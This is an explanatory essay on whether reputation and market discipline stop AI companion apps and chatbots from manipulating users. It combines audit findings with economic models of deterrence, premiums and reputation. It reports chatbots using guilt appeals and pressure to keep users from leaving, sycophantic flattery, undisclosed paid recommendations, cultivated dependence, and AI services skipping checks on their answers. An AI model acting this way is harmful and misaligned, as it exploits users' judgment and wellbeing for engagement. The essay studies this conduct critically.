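# When reputation stops AI products from manipulating their users, and when it fails

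## What counts as manipulation, and how buyers could punish it

Market discipline deters companies from bad conduct through the expected loss of customers and sales, without legal force. It works through reputation, which is how buyers expect a company to treat them, based on its past conduct. Because an AI chatbot converses, remembers and adapts, it can mistreat users by flattering or pressuring them, and the company selling it can gain if they stay longer and pay more as a result. But those users may also find out, quit and warn others. Economists were debating which of these effects is stronger, for sellers in general, long before AI chatbots were on the market.

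Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner to talk to, provide a clear case. A user says it is time to log off, and the app replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an audit of six popular apps for such replies. A language model played the user, chatted for four rounds and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The sixth, a wellness app named Flourish, never did this. Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, all of which grow with time spent. In the same team's experiments, the manipulative replies prolonged chats but also made people more inclined to quit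 the app.

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) reports that a year later no authority had announced any enforcement action under the ban. China has gone further on paper, with draft rules on companion services that, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described them, forbade providers from making it hard for users to leave. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Elsewhere, and in the many cases too small for a regulator to pursue, stopping manipulation is left to users and people deciding whether to become users.

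### Manipulation, persuasion, error and poor quality

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a user's judgment in a way the user would object to if they understood it. Philosophers have proposed narrower definitions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. "Hidden" means that the target is not aware of the influence and could not easily find it by trying to work out what was affecting their choice.

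The guilt appeal fits this definition badly, because the user can see the plea. Susser and colleagues would probably class it as an attempt at manipulation that failed to stay hidden. Once people see that someone is trying to guilt them, they can take that into account like any other fact. One could answer that users see only the words, and may not realise that saying goodbye triggers the plea or that staying longer earns the company money.

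The choice of definition matters a lot for market discipline. If manipulation must stay hidden to count, users don't notice the successful cases, so customers can punish only the failed attempts. Under the broader definition, whether users notice manipulation is an empirical question.

European law also reflects the broader view. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist.

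It also covers manipulation that no human intended, a point on which the Commission differs from Susser and colleagues. A model can pick up manipulative habits from its training data, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model's later behaviour. So a company may profit from guilt appeals that nobody on its staff wrote. It might notice only that sessions have grown longer, and have little reason to ask why.

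However, the Act covers only a narrow range of harms. A companion app that engages users by seeming human is not banned unless it is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A plea that takes five minutes of a user's time would almost certainly not qualify. EU consumer law has no such harm threshold and might cover some of these cases, but preventing the small, frequent, mildly unpleasant ones would depend mostly on how customers react.

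Persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can weigh. A chatbot that tells a free user what the paid plan adds and what it costs is persuading, as is most advertising. Coercion is also done openly, but it works by removing options. Errors are also distinct from manipulation. A chatbot that invents a court ruling misleads its user, but the company gains nothing by it, and the Commission generally treats such incidental fabrications as outside the ban if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. Poor quality, such as clumsy translation or slow replies, disappoints people without distorting their choices.

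A company usually wants to fix errors and bad quality, or at worst is unwilling to pay for the fix, whereas manipulation makes money for as long as it lasts. The distinction blurs when a model's mistakes consistently favor what the user hoped to hear and users reward it with high ratings, because "error" is then no longer a good description.

### The main forms in AI products

That last case is close to sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than is warranted. For example, a model might tell someone that their weak business plan is brilliant. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this tendency to training on consumers' preferences, and warn that it raises satisfaction in the short run but may distort what people believe.

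The manipulation in the opening case is pressure to stay. The audit sorted this pressure into six tactics. The most common, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted that the chatbot would suffer, or tempted the user with something they would miss by leaving. A few continued the conversation as though the user hadn't said goodbye. In the most extreme tactic, the chatbot described itself grabbing the user by the arm.

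Undisclosed advertising is when a chatbot recommends something because a third party paid for the recommendation, and the user does not know. The Commission's examples of manipulation include a similar practice, in which a system secretly infers consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. Paid recommendations are easier to hide in a conversational product than on a web page, because a paid sentence can look just like an unpaid one.

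Cultivated dependence is the slowest of the four and the hardest to separate from good service. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes apps with human-like avatars, customisable personalities and the ability to adapt to each user's preferences, and users who report deep emotional attachment to them. It also cites research in which companions relieved loneliness. The same features could plausibly produce both results. In *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for the AI Act to recognise psychological damage from dependency without requiring proof of physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already count psychological harm, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to measure and may build up before anyone sees it.

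### What a buyer can check

Whether customers can punish manipulation depends first on what they can find out. Economists classify goods on this basis, starting with Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. After a car repair, for example, the owner knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from this worry about having paid for something unnecessary and surveys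 the conditions under which markets deter fraud by experts.

An AI product is usually all three at once, so it makes more sense to sort its features than the product as a whole:

| Kind of good | When the buyer can judge it | Example in an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying | The monthly price of a chatbot subscription |
| Experience | After some use | Whether a coding assistant's programs run |
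| Credence | Not even after use | Whether a chatbot's advice on a pension was the best available |

The forms of manipulation fall in different rows. A guilt appeal is an experience feature, since anyone who says goodbye a few times will encounter it. Sycophancy and undisclosed advertising are much closer to credence features. The user with the business plan enjoyed the praise and may never learn what a franker adviser would have said. If the business fails, many other things could explain the failure. Dependence seems pleasant at first, and the user may only be able to judge it once leaving has become difficult.

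### From the user's discovery to the company's loss

For customers to deter manipulation, four things have to happen in order.

1. The user notices. This fails when the influence is hidden, when it feels good, or when the user takes it for an accident. Susser and colleagues remark that people learn of manipulation only afterwards, if they ever do. Noticing that something is wrong is also not enough, because the user has to trace it to the product. A person who has grown lonelier over a year of nightly chats may blame the year.

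2. Others learn of it. One lost subscriber means little to a company with millions. The link breaks if users are too embarrassed to talk about what they tell a chatbot, or if their complaints scatter and never add up to a pattern. Private, personalised conversations make this worse, since no two customers see the same product.

3. Customers leave, or stay away in the first place. They may not, even if they know everything. A user may have years of stored conversations in the app, or be fond of the character, or see no rival that behaves better. Some people dislike a practice and put up with it, as anyone who has sat through a budget airline's sales announcements can confirm.

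4. The company loses more than it gained. The manipulation brought in money at once, whereas the lost sales come later and are uncertain. A company that is short of cash, or racing for growth, or planning to sell itself next year may not care about them much. Nor may one whose customers were going to leave anyway, and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps already suffer high long-run churn, the rate at which customers quit.

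The links work in series, so moderate weakness in two of them is enough to make the punishment weak. Suppose one user in five notices a practice and one in four of those leaves. The company then loses one customer in twenty, unless word spreads, and may well have gained more from using the practice on the other nineteen than it lost. Economists express the fourth link as a condition comparing the immediate gain from misconduct with the profit from future sales it puts at risk.

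### Two views of what competition does

On the optimistic view, sellers who depend on repeat customers will police themselves. Chatbot subscriptions seem to fit, because customers decide every month whether to renew, disappointed ones can try other chatbots, and a rival can win business by behaving better. This can work even if the company isn't virtuous, as long as it wants next year's revenue and expects customers to remember how it treated them.

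George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, both Nobel laureates in economics, take the other side in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools*. They use "phish" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisherman's interest and not their own. Akerlof explained the reasoning in a 2015 interview with the IMF. People make errors, as psychology shows, and in an economic equilibrium no chance of unusual profit goes untaken. So if a human weakness can be turned into profit, some business will exploit it, and the result is what Akerlof and Shiller call a phishing equilibrium. This happens without malice because, as a reviewer in The New York Review of Books put the argument, firms that decline to exploit people lose out to firms that do. For AI companies, this implies that a new rival could make manipulation worse by being better at holding on to users.

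According to a reply published by Econlib, the argument, taken literally, implies that the sensible course is to buy nothing at all. People do buy things, mostly without being cheated, and the reply's explanation is a mix of competition, cultural norms and regulation. The objection is fair, but this explanation implies that competition alone has not been protecting buyers.

Akerlof's own best example suggests that both sides have a point. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, spent most of a century building reputations for accuracy. The firms that sought ratings then wanted accurate ones and did not go elsewhere over a low grade. As finance became more competitive, low grades began to lose agencies business, and the agencies systematically overrated mortgage-backed securities while investors went on trusting them. The crash of 2008 suddenly exposed the overrating.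 Reputation had worked for as long as the paying customers rewarded honesty. A chatbot user who rates flattery highly and marks down blunt answers puts similar pressure on an AI company, although this user is also the one who relies on the answer.

Both sides assume that companies follow profit, so they disagree mostly about how often customers discover their mistakes in time to act on them. The audit of companion apps does not clearly support either side. Manipulative replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz and 57% on Talkie, but 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. If the need for repeat customers restrained these sellers, the figures should be near zero, and if competition forced every firm to exploit the same weakness, they should be closer together. Advertising does not explain the spread, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads. Flourish, the only app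 with no manipulative replies, is run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. That fits Akerlof and Shiller's emphasis on incentives, but it is a single app, and its makers built it for wellbeing from the start.

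## When future sales are worth more than the gain from manipulating

A companion app that starts appealing to guilt when users say goodbye earns more this month but may earn less in every later month. Whether a profit-seeking company would accept that trade depends on a few quantities, which economists combine in a standard way.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the app earns a profit π in every period, such as a billing month, as long as it treats users honestly. Manipulating them for one period adds g to that period's profit. The company also cares less about later money. It gives next period's profit a weight δ, the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.9, a profit of 10 next month counts as 9 today, and the same profit a month later counts as 8.1. Honest conduct forever is then worth

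π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1−δ)

which comes to 100 if π is 10. Ten of that arrives now. The other 90, or δπ/(1−δ), is still to come.

Now let the company manipulate once and then go back to behaving. It collects π + g this period. With probability d, the detection probability, users notice what happened and trace it to the product. A share λ of future business, the exit response, then disappears for good. On average the company keeps 1 − dλ of its future profit. It has gained g and lost dλ times the future profit, so honesty pays at least as well when

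g ≤ d·λ·δπ/(1−δ)

This is the deterrence condition, and it includes all four links from the user's discovery to the company's loss. The term d covers whether the user notices the manipulation, and λ covers both how the news spreads and whether customers leave. The remaining terms weigh the profit at stake and the company's patience against the gain from manipulation.

The table works through three cases, with π at 10 and g at 5 throughout.

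| Case | d | λ | δ | Expected loss | Does manipulating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18 | No |
| Users rarely notice | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| The company is short-sighted | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |

In the starting case, the chance of detection could fall from one in two to about one in seven before manipulation became profitable, or δ could fall to about 0.71. In the earlier example, where one user in five noticed and one in four of those left, dλ is 0.05 and the expected loss is 4.5. That is slightly less than the gain from manipulating, so the company would manipulate.

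A δ of 0.5 is less extreme than it may look, because the discount factor also has to cover the chance that the company will shut down before it earns the later profit. If a company would otherwise use a δ of 0.9 but has a one-in-five chance of shutting down each period, its combined δ is 0.72. Its expected loss is then about 5.1, barely more than the gain.

Slow detection similarly weakens reputation. If users take n periods to notice a practice, the δ in the numerator becomes δⁿ, and in the starting case a practice that takes them fourteen periods to notice is worth adopting. *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a lag.

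A real company may keep manipulating rather than stop after one period. If it manipulates in every period, and g shrinks along with its customer base, its total profit is (π+g)/(1−δ(1−dλ)). Comparing this with the profit from honesty, π/(1−δ), gives the same inequality as for manipulating once. In the starting case, permanent manipulation is worth about 54, against 100 for honesty. When users rarely notice, it is worth about 127. So a company that finds it profitable to manipulate once will also find it profitable to continue.

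### When users blame honest companies

Users also get angry at companies that did nothing wrong. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best one available, and the user might suspect a paid placement. Let f be the probability that users blame an honest company in a given period, and suppose the same share λ of its business leaves when they do. The value V of staying honest is then this period's profit plus whatever survives of the future:

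V = π + δ(1−fλ)V, so V = π/(1−δ(1−fλ))

With false alarms in the picture, d is the chance of blame in a period when the company does manipulate. The deterrence condition becomes

g ≤ δλ(d−f)V

With f at 0.1, the deterrent in the starting case falls from 18 to about 10.6, for two reasons. Honesty now lowers the chance of blame by 0.4 instead of 0.5, which alone would reduce the deterrent to 14.4. The company also has less to protect, because some customers keep leaving an honest business without good reason, which lowers its value from 100 to 73.5. If users blamed manipulators with probability 0.12, compared with 0.1 for honest companies, the deterrent would be about 0.5.

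The same structure appears in work on online auctions. Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, modelled a seller whose goods sometimes disappoint even when the seller makes an effort, and disappoint more often when the seller doesn't. The buyer sees the goods but not the effort. Dellarocas found that publishing only the latest rating works as well as publishing the whole history. Buyers in this model already know what the seller is capable of, so ratings serve only to deter low effort, and older ratings don't add to the deterrent. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* links the efficiency that such a market must lose to the probability that cooperating sellers receive "unfair" bad ratings.

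*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) measured how many sales honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints in a simulated market. Thirty sellers offered products from real catalogues, language models wrote the listings, and the platform saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. When the platform cut a seller's reputation in proportion to complaints, honest sellers kept 91% of their sales. Under two standard reputation rules, they kept 96%. They kept all their sales only when the platform ignored complaints up to roughly the level an honest seller would attract.

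Such tolerance lets a calculating cheat mislead buyers just rarely enough to stay under the limit. The resulting harm was small at first, 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.125 when Yang and colleagues made false complaints four times as common. Deterrence collapsed when the detection rate came close to the rate of false complaints, as the d−f term predicts.

The calculation also assumes that a seller who loses customers works out why, and the experiment casts some doubt on this. The penalty by itself barely changed how often the AI sellers invented product features. They cut back sharply only when a note shown after their score fell prompted them to reconsider what might have hurt their reputation and sales. These were four older models, and a company has analysts who can look into why customers leave. But a company that sees only that more people are cancelling could also draw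 the wrong lesson and respond with more guilt appeals.

### Why honesty needs a margin

The examples so far assumed a profit of 10 per period. If competition pushed the price down to cost, π would be zero and there would be no deterrent, no matter how alert the users or how patient the company.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) made this point under ideal conditions for reputation. In its model, buyers share everything they know freely, and after one bad purchase nobody buys from that firm again, so d and λ, as used above, are both 1. No court enforces promises, and managers care only about money. Even so, a firm whose price just covers its costs will always cheat, because it wasn't making any profit from the customers it loses. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality that they can check in advance, so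 they avoid being cheated but can't buy anything better.

The remedy is for buyers to pay more than the product costs to make. Klein and Leffler call the extra a kind of "protection money" and credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metals. The premium also makes cheating more profitable, since a cheat collects it on everything it sells. But a cheat collects it for only one period, while an honest firm keeps collecting it. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough premium will keep firms honest unless cheating would let a firm increase its output by more than twenty times what it would sell honestly.

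That proviso could matter for software, which costs little to supply to one more user. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to fail where a cheat can expand output cheaply, and their extreme example is money, which costs almost nothing to print. The risk is smaller for a chatbot company than for an issuer of money, because the company still has to find the extra users. If it already serves much of the market, it can't multiply its sales by twenty in a month.

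Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. Shapiro (1980), in the working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives it by comparing two plans. A firm with a good name can sell quality q forever at price p(q), or it can secretly drop to the minimum quality q₀, pocket the difference once and leave the market. If c is the cost of production and r the interest rate, the honest plan wins only if

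p(q) ≥ c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q₀))

Competition pushes the price down to that level and no further. Suppose an honest service costs 10 per user to run, a shoddy one costs 4, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The premium is then 0.6 and the price 10.6. Cheating would earn 6.6 once, while honesty earns 0.6 per period starting now, which also has a present value of 6.6.

This is the deterrence condition in another form. An interest rate r corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1+r), and substituting that in gives a minimum profit of

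π ≥ r·g/(dλ)

If d and λ are both 1, the minimum is r times g. This is Shapiro's premium, except that g in his case is the savings from poor quality rather than the gain from manipulation. Shapiro also found that when buyers might fail to observe quality, the premium is inversely proportional to the chance that they observe it. In the starting case above, the company needs a profit of about 2.8 per period to stay honest. It needs about 28 if users notice only one time in twenty, and 25 if δ is 0.5. Few products could sustain margins that high when rivals sell something that looks the same for less.

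Both papers point out that frequent purchases help discipline sellers. A yearly discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a monthly one of about 0.991, which lowers the profit needed per period from 2.8 to about 0.22 if g, d and λ stay the same. Monthly subscriptions should discipline sellers better than annual plans, although users are less likely to notice manipulation within a single month.

Free users have less protection. Someone who pays nothing, sees no advertisements and will never subscribe costs money to serve, so the company is slightly better off when that person leaves. Free users' protection comes from the company's hope of earning from them later, or its concern that they might warn paying customers. The same is true of subscribers who cost more to serve than they pay.

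Shapiro found that raising the legal minimum quality reduces what a seller can save by cheating, and therefore the premium that buyers of good products have to pay. Buyers who would have been content with something cheaper and worse lose out. A ban on the most profitable kinds of manipulation should similarly reduce g, the gain from manipulating, so that a smaller loss of future sales would be enough to deter it.

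### Brand investment as a bond

Klein and Leffler argue that new firms attracted by a lasting premium can't compete it away by cutting prices, because buyers who understand the situation treat a lower price as a sign that the seller plans to cheat. Firms instead compete the profits away by spending money on logos, shopfronts and advertising until the spending equals the value of all the future premiums. In Shapiro's version, a new firm spends the money on its customers, by selling good products at the price of poor ones until buyers trust it. In the example above, that means losing 6 per user at first in order to earn 0.6 per period later. Either way, the owners make no more than a normal return over the life of the firm, but at any given moment they still have future premiums to lose.

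Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. A firm that cheats forfeits it, because a logo is worthless once nobody trusts the name. Only spending that the firm cannot recover elsewhere counts. For an AI company, this would include the money it has spent making its name familiar but exclude most of what it pays for computer chips, since it could sell the chips or rent them out after a scandal.

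Klein and Leffler accept that money a firm has already spent doesn't directly affect what it does next. The prospect of losing future premiums deters the firm from cheating. The spending lets buyers infer that those premiums exist, because no firm would spend so much on a name unless it expected to earn the money back. On their account, this is why a firm might want the public to know how much it paid a celebrity to endorse its product, and why the celebrity needn't use it. They add that a firm with many products puts all of them at stake, provided that customers who feel cheated by one stop buying the others. A large technology company with a chatbot would then have more to lose than a start-up whose only product is a companion app, but it's unclear whether people would cancel their email over something a chatbot said.

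The bond fails if everyone knows when the firm will close. In its last period the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and buyers who expect this won't pay a premium. The firm then has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that the bond can hold if the closing date is uncertain, because there is always some chance of further sales.

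Their model also assumes that a disgraced firm cannot start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) drops that assumption to study autonomous AI agents that sell services on blockchains, where a new identity costs little. It finds that cheap restarts make reputation a weaker deterrent to cheating. It also finds that a better reputation brings in more business, which makes the reputation worth more to keep but also increases what the seller can gain by cheating.

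When reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share of each sale that a cheat could take exceeds the honest fee added up over all future periods. That total is the fee divided by 1 minus the discount factor. In the paper's numerical example, a cheat can take 70% and the honest fee is 6%. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future fees add up to 60%, less than the 70% from cheating, so an agent this impatient is more tempted to cheat as its reputation grows. At 0.95 they add up to 120%, and a better reputation makes the agent safer.

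### AI services that can skip the checking

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) applies the theory directly to AI. The sellers in the paper are services that take a user's question, buy an answer from a large language model and resell it. The service can first check the answer for hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Checking costs money, and the user can't see whether the service did it. Skipping the check poses the same problem as manipulation, though it isn't manipulation itself, because the service profits immediately from something the user would object to.

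In the model, each service posts a price and names the language model it uses, and the user picks a service. In every period the user pays, and the service chooses how much effort e to put into checking its answer, at a cost of e²/8. Checking lowers the probability of a wrong answer from h₀ to h = h₀·exp(−0.7e). If the answer is right, the user stays with the service for another period; if it is wrong, the user sees this and leaves the market. New users who know nothing of the past replace those who leave, so word of mouth has no effect.

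A service that skips the checks saves their cost c and raises the chance of losing the customer from h to h₀. It will do the checking only if

c ≤ δ(h₀ − h)V

where V is the value of keeping the customer. This is the deterrence condition with false alarms. The cost saved is g, h₀ is the chance of blame for a careless service, and h is the chance of blame for a careful one, whose checks still miss some errors. The exit response is 1, since every user who sees an error leaves.

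Competition lowers the price to the lowest level at which the service will still check, which Iyidogan and Ozkes call the enforcement price. It covers the fee for the language model, the cost of checking and a premium that makes the customer worth keeping.

In their numerical example, the enforcement price depends heavily on patience. The cheaper of two language models costs 0.05 per question and is wrong 20% of the time. Effort of 1 costs 0.125 and cuts the error rate to just under 10%. With δ at 0.95, the enforcement price is about 0.36, of which 0.19 is the premium. With δ at 0.5, the price rises to about 1.54, entirely because the premium rises to about 1.36.

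In the example, a low-stakes user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a wrong one. Answers checked at this level are worth about 0.75 to them, so they would buy at 0.36 but not at 1.54. When δ is below about 0.73, low-stakes users cannot get answers checked this carefully at any price they would accept. A high-stakes user, such as a lawyer, gains 3 or loses 10 and would pay up to about 1.71, which is enough to keep even the impatient service honest.

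The main theorem is that services check more when a larger share of their users have high stakes. With δ at 0.95, checking at effort 1 raises a high-stakes user's gain per question, net of the price, from 0.35 to about 1.35. It lowers a low-stakes user's net gain from 0.45 to 0.39, so low-stakes users benefit only because the service lasts longer before an error ends it. Once about a quarter of users have high stakes, it also becomes worthwhile to buy answers from the more expensive model, which is wrong 13% of the time.

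In the example, effort levels off at about 1.97. Iyidogan and Ozkes put the error rate at that level below 2%, but their formula gives about 5% for the cheaper model. Careful services would therefore keep losing customers at a noticeable rate because of honest mistakes.

The theorem suggests that demanding customers protect casual ones who use the same product, but it assumes that every user gets the same contract. If an AI company sells a carefully checked version to law firms and a different one to everybody else, the lawyers' vigilance doesn't protect a teenager using a companion app.

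The result also depends on users noticing errors. If they noticed only one wrong answer in ten, then even with δ at 0.95 the same formula would put the enforcement price at about 0.95, which is more than a low-stakes user would pay. Buyers needn't judge quality perfectly. In Rogerson (1983), *Reputation and Product Quality*, they judge it imperfectly even after using the product, and better firms still end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave disappointed. But buyers have to act on what they see. In the simulated markets of *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), repeated dealing did little to restrain dishonest AI experts because the AI customers didn't punish them.

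Flattery pleases users, whereas a wrong answer annoys them once they spot it. If users leave a blunt chatbot more often than a flattering one, f is larger than d and the right-hand side of the condition is negative. The company would then lose customers by being honest, so it would have a reason to flatter even if flattery earned it nothing extra today.

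## How buyers form and revise beliefs about an AI company

The deterrence condition assumes that some share of customers leaves after noticing manipulation. Whether they should leave depends on how much they can learn about the company from a bad experience, because honest companies also sell products that annoy people. Economists usually model this by assuming that a company is either honest or manipulative and that buyers can't see which. The company's reputation is then the probability buyers assign to its being honest.

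### Learning from complaints

Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the company behind a new chatbot is honest. If it is, 5% of uses will give the user some cause for complaint, such as a recommendation that looks paid for. If it is manipulative, 20% will. (These rates play the part of f and d in the deterrence condition.) After one complaint, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

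P(honest | complaint) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20) ≈ 0.37

Ten uses without a complaint would instead have raised the belief to about 0.93. The table shows the same calculation for companies whose manipulation is harder to spot.

| Complaint rate if manipulative | Belief after one complaint | Belief after ten uneventful uses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 6% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
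| 3% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Users learn almost nothing when the rate is 6%. If the company is manipulative, the belief takes about 22 uses on average to fall from 0.7 to 0.1 when the rate is 20%, and about 3,100 when it is 6%. Few people will use a chatbot 3,100 times before they have to decide whether to renew.

The 3% row covers flattery, which causes fewer complaints than honesty does. A complaint is then evidence of honesty, but only a user who knows that flattery reduces complaints will read it that way. A user who wrongly expects manipulation to cause complaints in 20% of uses will take ten uses in a row without a complaint as strong evidence of honesty, even though the flatterer has a 74% chance of producing such a run and the honest company only 60%.

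*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake about facts rather than companies. A user guesses at a pattern, and the chatbot responds with examples that fit the guess instead of examples drawn at random. The user mistakes them for independent evidence, so even without wishful thinking, updating correctly by Bayes' rule makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth.

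### Why a selfish company might act like an honest one

A company that knows how buyers form beliefs can act to change those beliefs. Economists first worked this out for a reputation for toughness. In a puzzle devised by Reinhard Selten, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so it won't fight in the last town, where it has no later competitors to deter. The last competitor will therefore enter whatever the store did before, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter nobody either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, and to a brand with a known closing date. Yet most people would expect the store to fight early on.

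Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the puzzle by assuming that competitors see a small probability p that the store likes fighting. A store that doesn't like it will then fight anyway, because giving in even once would prove it weak and bring in every later competitor. If a competitor gains b by entering unopposed and loses 1−b in a price war, it stays out as long as p is greater than bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left. With b at one half, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough when ten or more towns remain, since the threshold at ten towns is 1 in 1,024. A weak store starts giving in only near the end.

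Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached the same conclusion in a companion article, in which a store recovers its losses from an early price war by discouraging later entrants. Kreps and Wilson credit them with showing that this can happen even if every competitor knows the store is weak, so long as none can be sure that the others know it too.

A reputation for honesty can work like a reputation for toughness. If users strongly suspect that a chatbot company cares only about profit but allow some chance that it is honest on principle, a selfish company with a long future has a reason to treat them as an honest one would.

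Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, used this reasoning to derive a guaranteed minimum profit. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the result with a game that is easy to apply to a chatbot company. The company's profit per period is as follows.

| | Users rely on the chatbot | Users hold back |
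|---|---|---|
| Company is honest | 2 | 0 |
| Company manipulates | 3 | 1 |

The company always earns 1 more by manipulating users than by treating them honestly. Users want to rely on the chatbot only if they think honest treatment is at least as likely as not. If everyone knew the company was selfish, it could end up manipulating forever while users never relied on the chatbot, for a profit of 1 per period.

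Suppose users initially think there is a 1% chance that the company is the kind that is always honest, and suppose it does behave honestly in every period. Users hold back only when they think the chance of honest treatment is at most 50%. Each time they hold back and are treated honestly anyway, the probability they assign to the company being the honest kind at least doubles. Six doublings raise it from 1% to 64%, after which they rely on the chatbot. So users can wrongly hold back in at most six periods.

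Even if those six periods all come at the start, a company with a discount factor δ of 0.99 averages 2δ⁶, or about 1.88, per period, with later periods given less weight. A selfish company can always choose this path, so it earns at least that much in every equilibrium.

The same two economists extended the result to noisy evidence in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). Suppose users get a good impression two-thirds of the time when the company is honest and one-third of the time when it manipulates. The bound now depends on how badly users can mispredict what they see. Mailath and Samuelson measure this error by the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's true probability and the probability users gave it, averaged over possible observations. The total error over all periods can't exceed −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. When conduct was visible, each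 period in which users held back added at least 0.69 to the total. With noisy impressions, it may add as little as 0.057, so the limit on such periods rises from six to about 81.

If a period is a month, 81 periods is nearly seven years. At a δ of 0.99, the guarantee is worth less than the 1 per period that the company could earn from users who expect to be manipulated. It reaches about 1.84 only when δ is 0.999. A start-up with eighteen months of funding is much less patient than that.

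The guarantee also depends on users thinking that an honest company is possible. Mailath (2007) calls this condition critical in *Reputation Effects*, and it could easily fail for AI. If people decide that all chatbot companies manipulate, an honest one can't convince them otherwise, because they will attribute its good behaviour to something else.

People also have to try the product. Mailath and Samuelson consider a version in which customers who don't buy learn nothing about the firm's conduct. The guarantee then disappears, and the firm can earn zero profit forever even though customers think it may be honest. A free tier avoids this problem if the company treats free and paying users alike.

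### Why a good reputation may not last

A company that users trust completely earns 2 by being honest and 3 by manipulating them, so a selfish company is always tempted to manipulate. A good reputation also reduces the damage from the next complaint. In the opening example, a complaint lowers users' belief in a company from 0.7 to 0.37, but if their belief starts at 0.99, it falls only to 0.96. A selfish company eventually manipulates users at least occasionally, and over a long enough record, users can tell from its complaint rate that it is selfish.

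*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that, under fairly general conditions, buyers who see only noisy evidence of a selfish firm's conduct eventually learn that it is selfish. In Mailath and Samuelson's noisy version of the game above, a patient selfish company can initially expect an average profit of more than 1.75 and still be almost certain to end up manipulating in every period while users hold back.

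A company can eventually lose its reputation without contradicting the guarantee, because the guarantee is about the value of all future profit as seen from the start. A patient company cares a lot about the next hundred periods and very little about the distant ones in which its reputation is gone. Someone choosing a chatbot usually can't tell which stage its maker has reached.

The proof assumes that the company's type stays fixed as evidence accumulates. *Who wants a good reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) drops that assumption. In its model, "competent" firms can choose high or low effort, while "inept" firms can manage only low effort. From time to time a firm leaves and another takes over its name without customers knowing. These hidden replacements can sustain reputations. Buyers always suspect that the owner has changed, so even a long record never fully convinces them that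 the firm is competent, and a competent firm has to keep proving itself.

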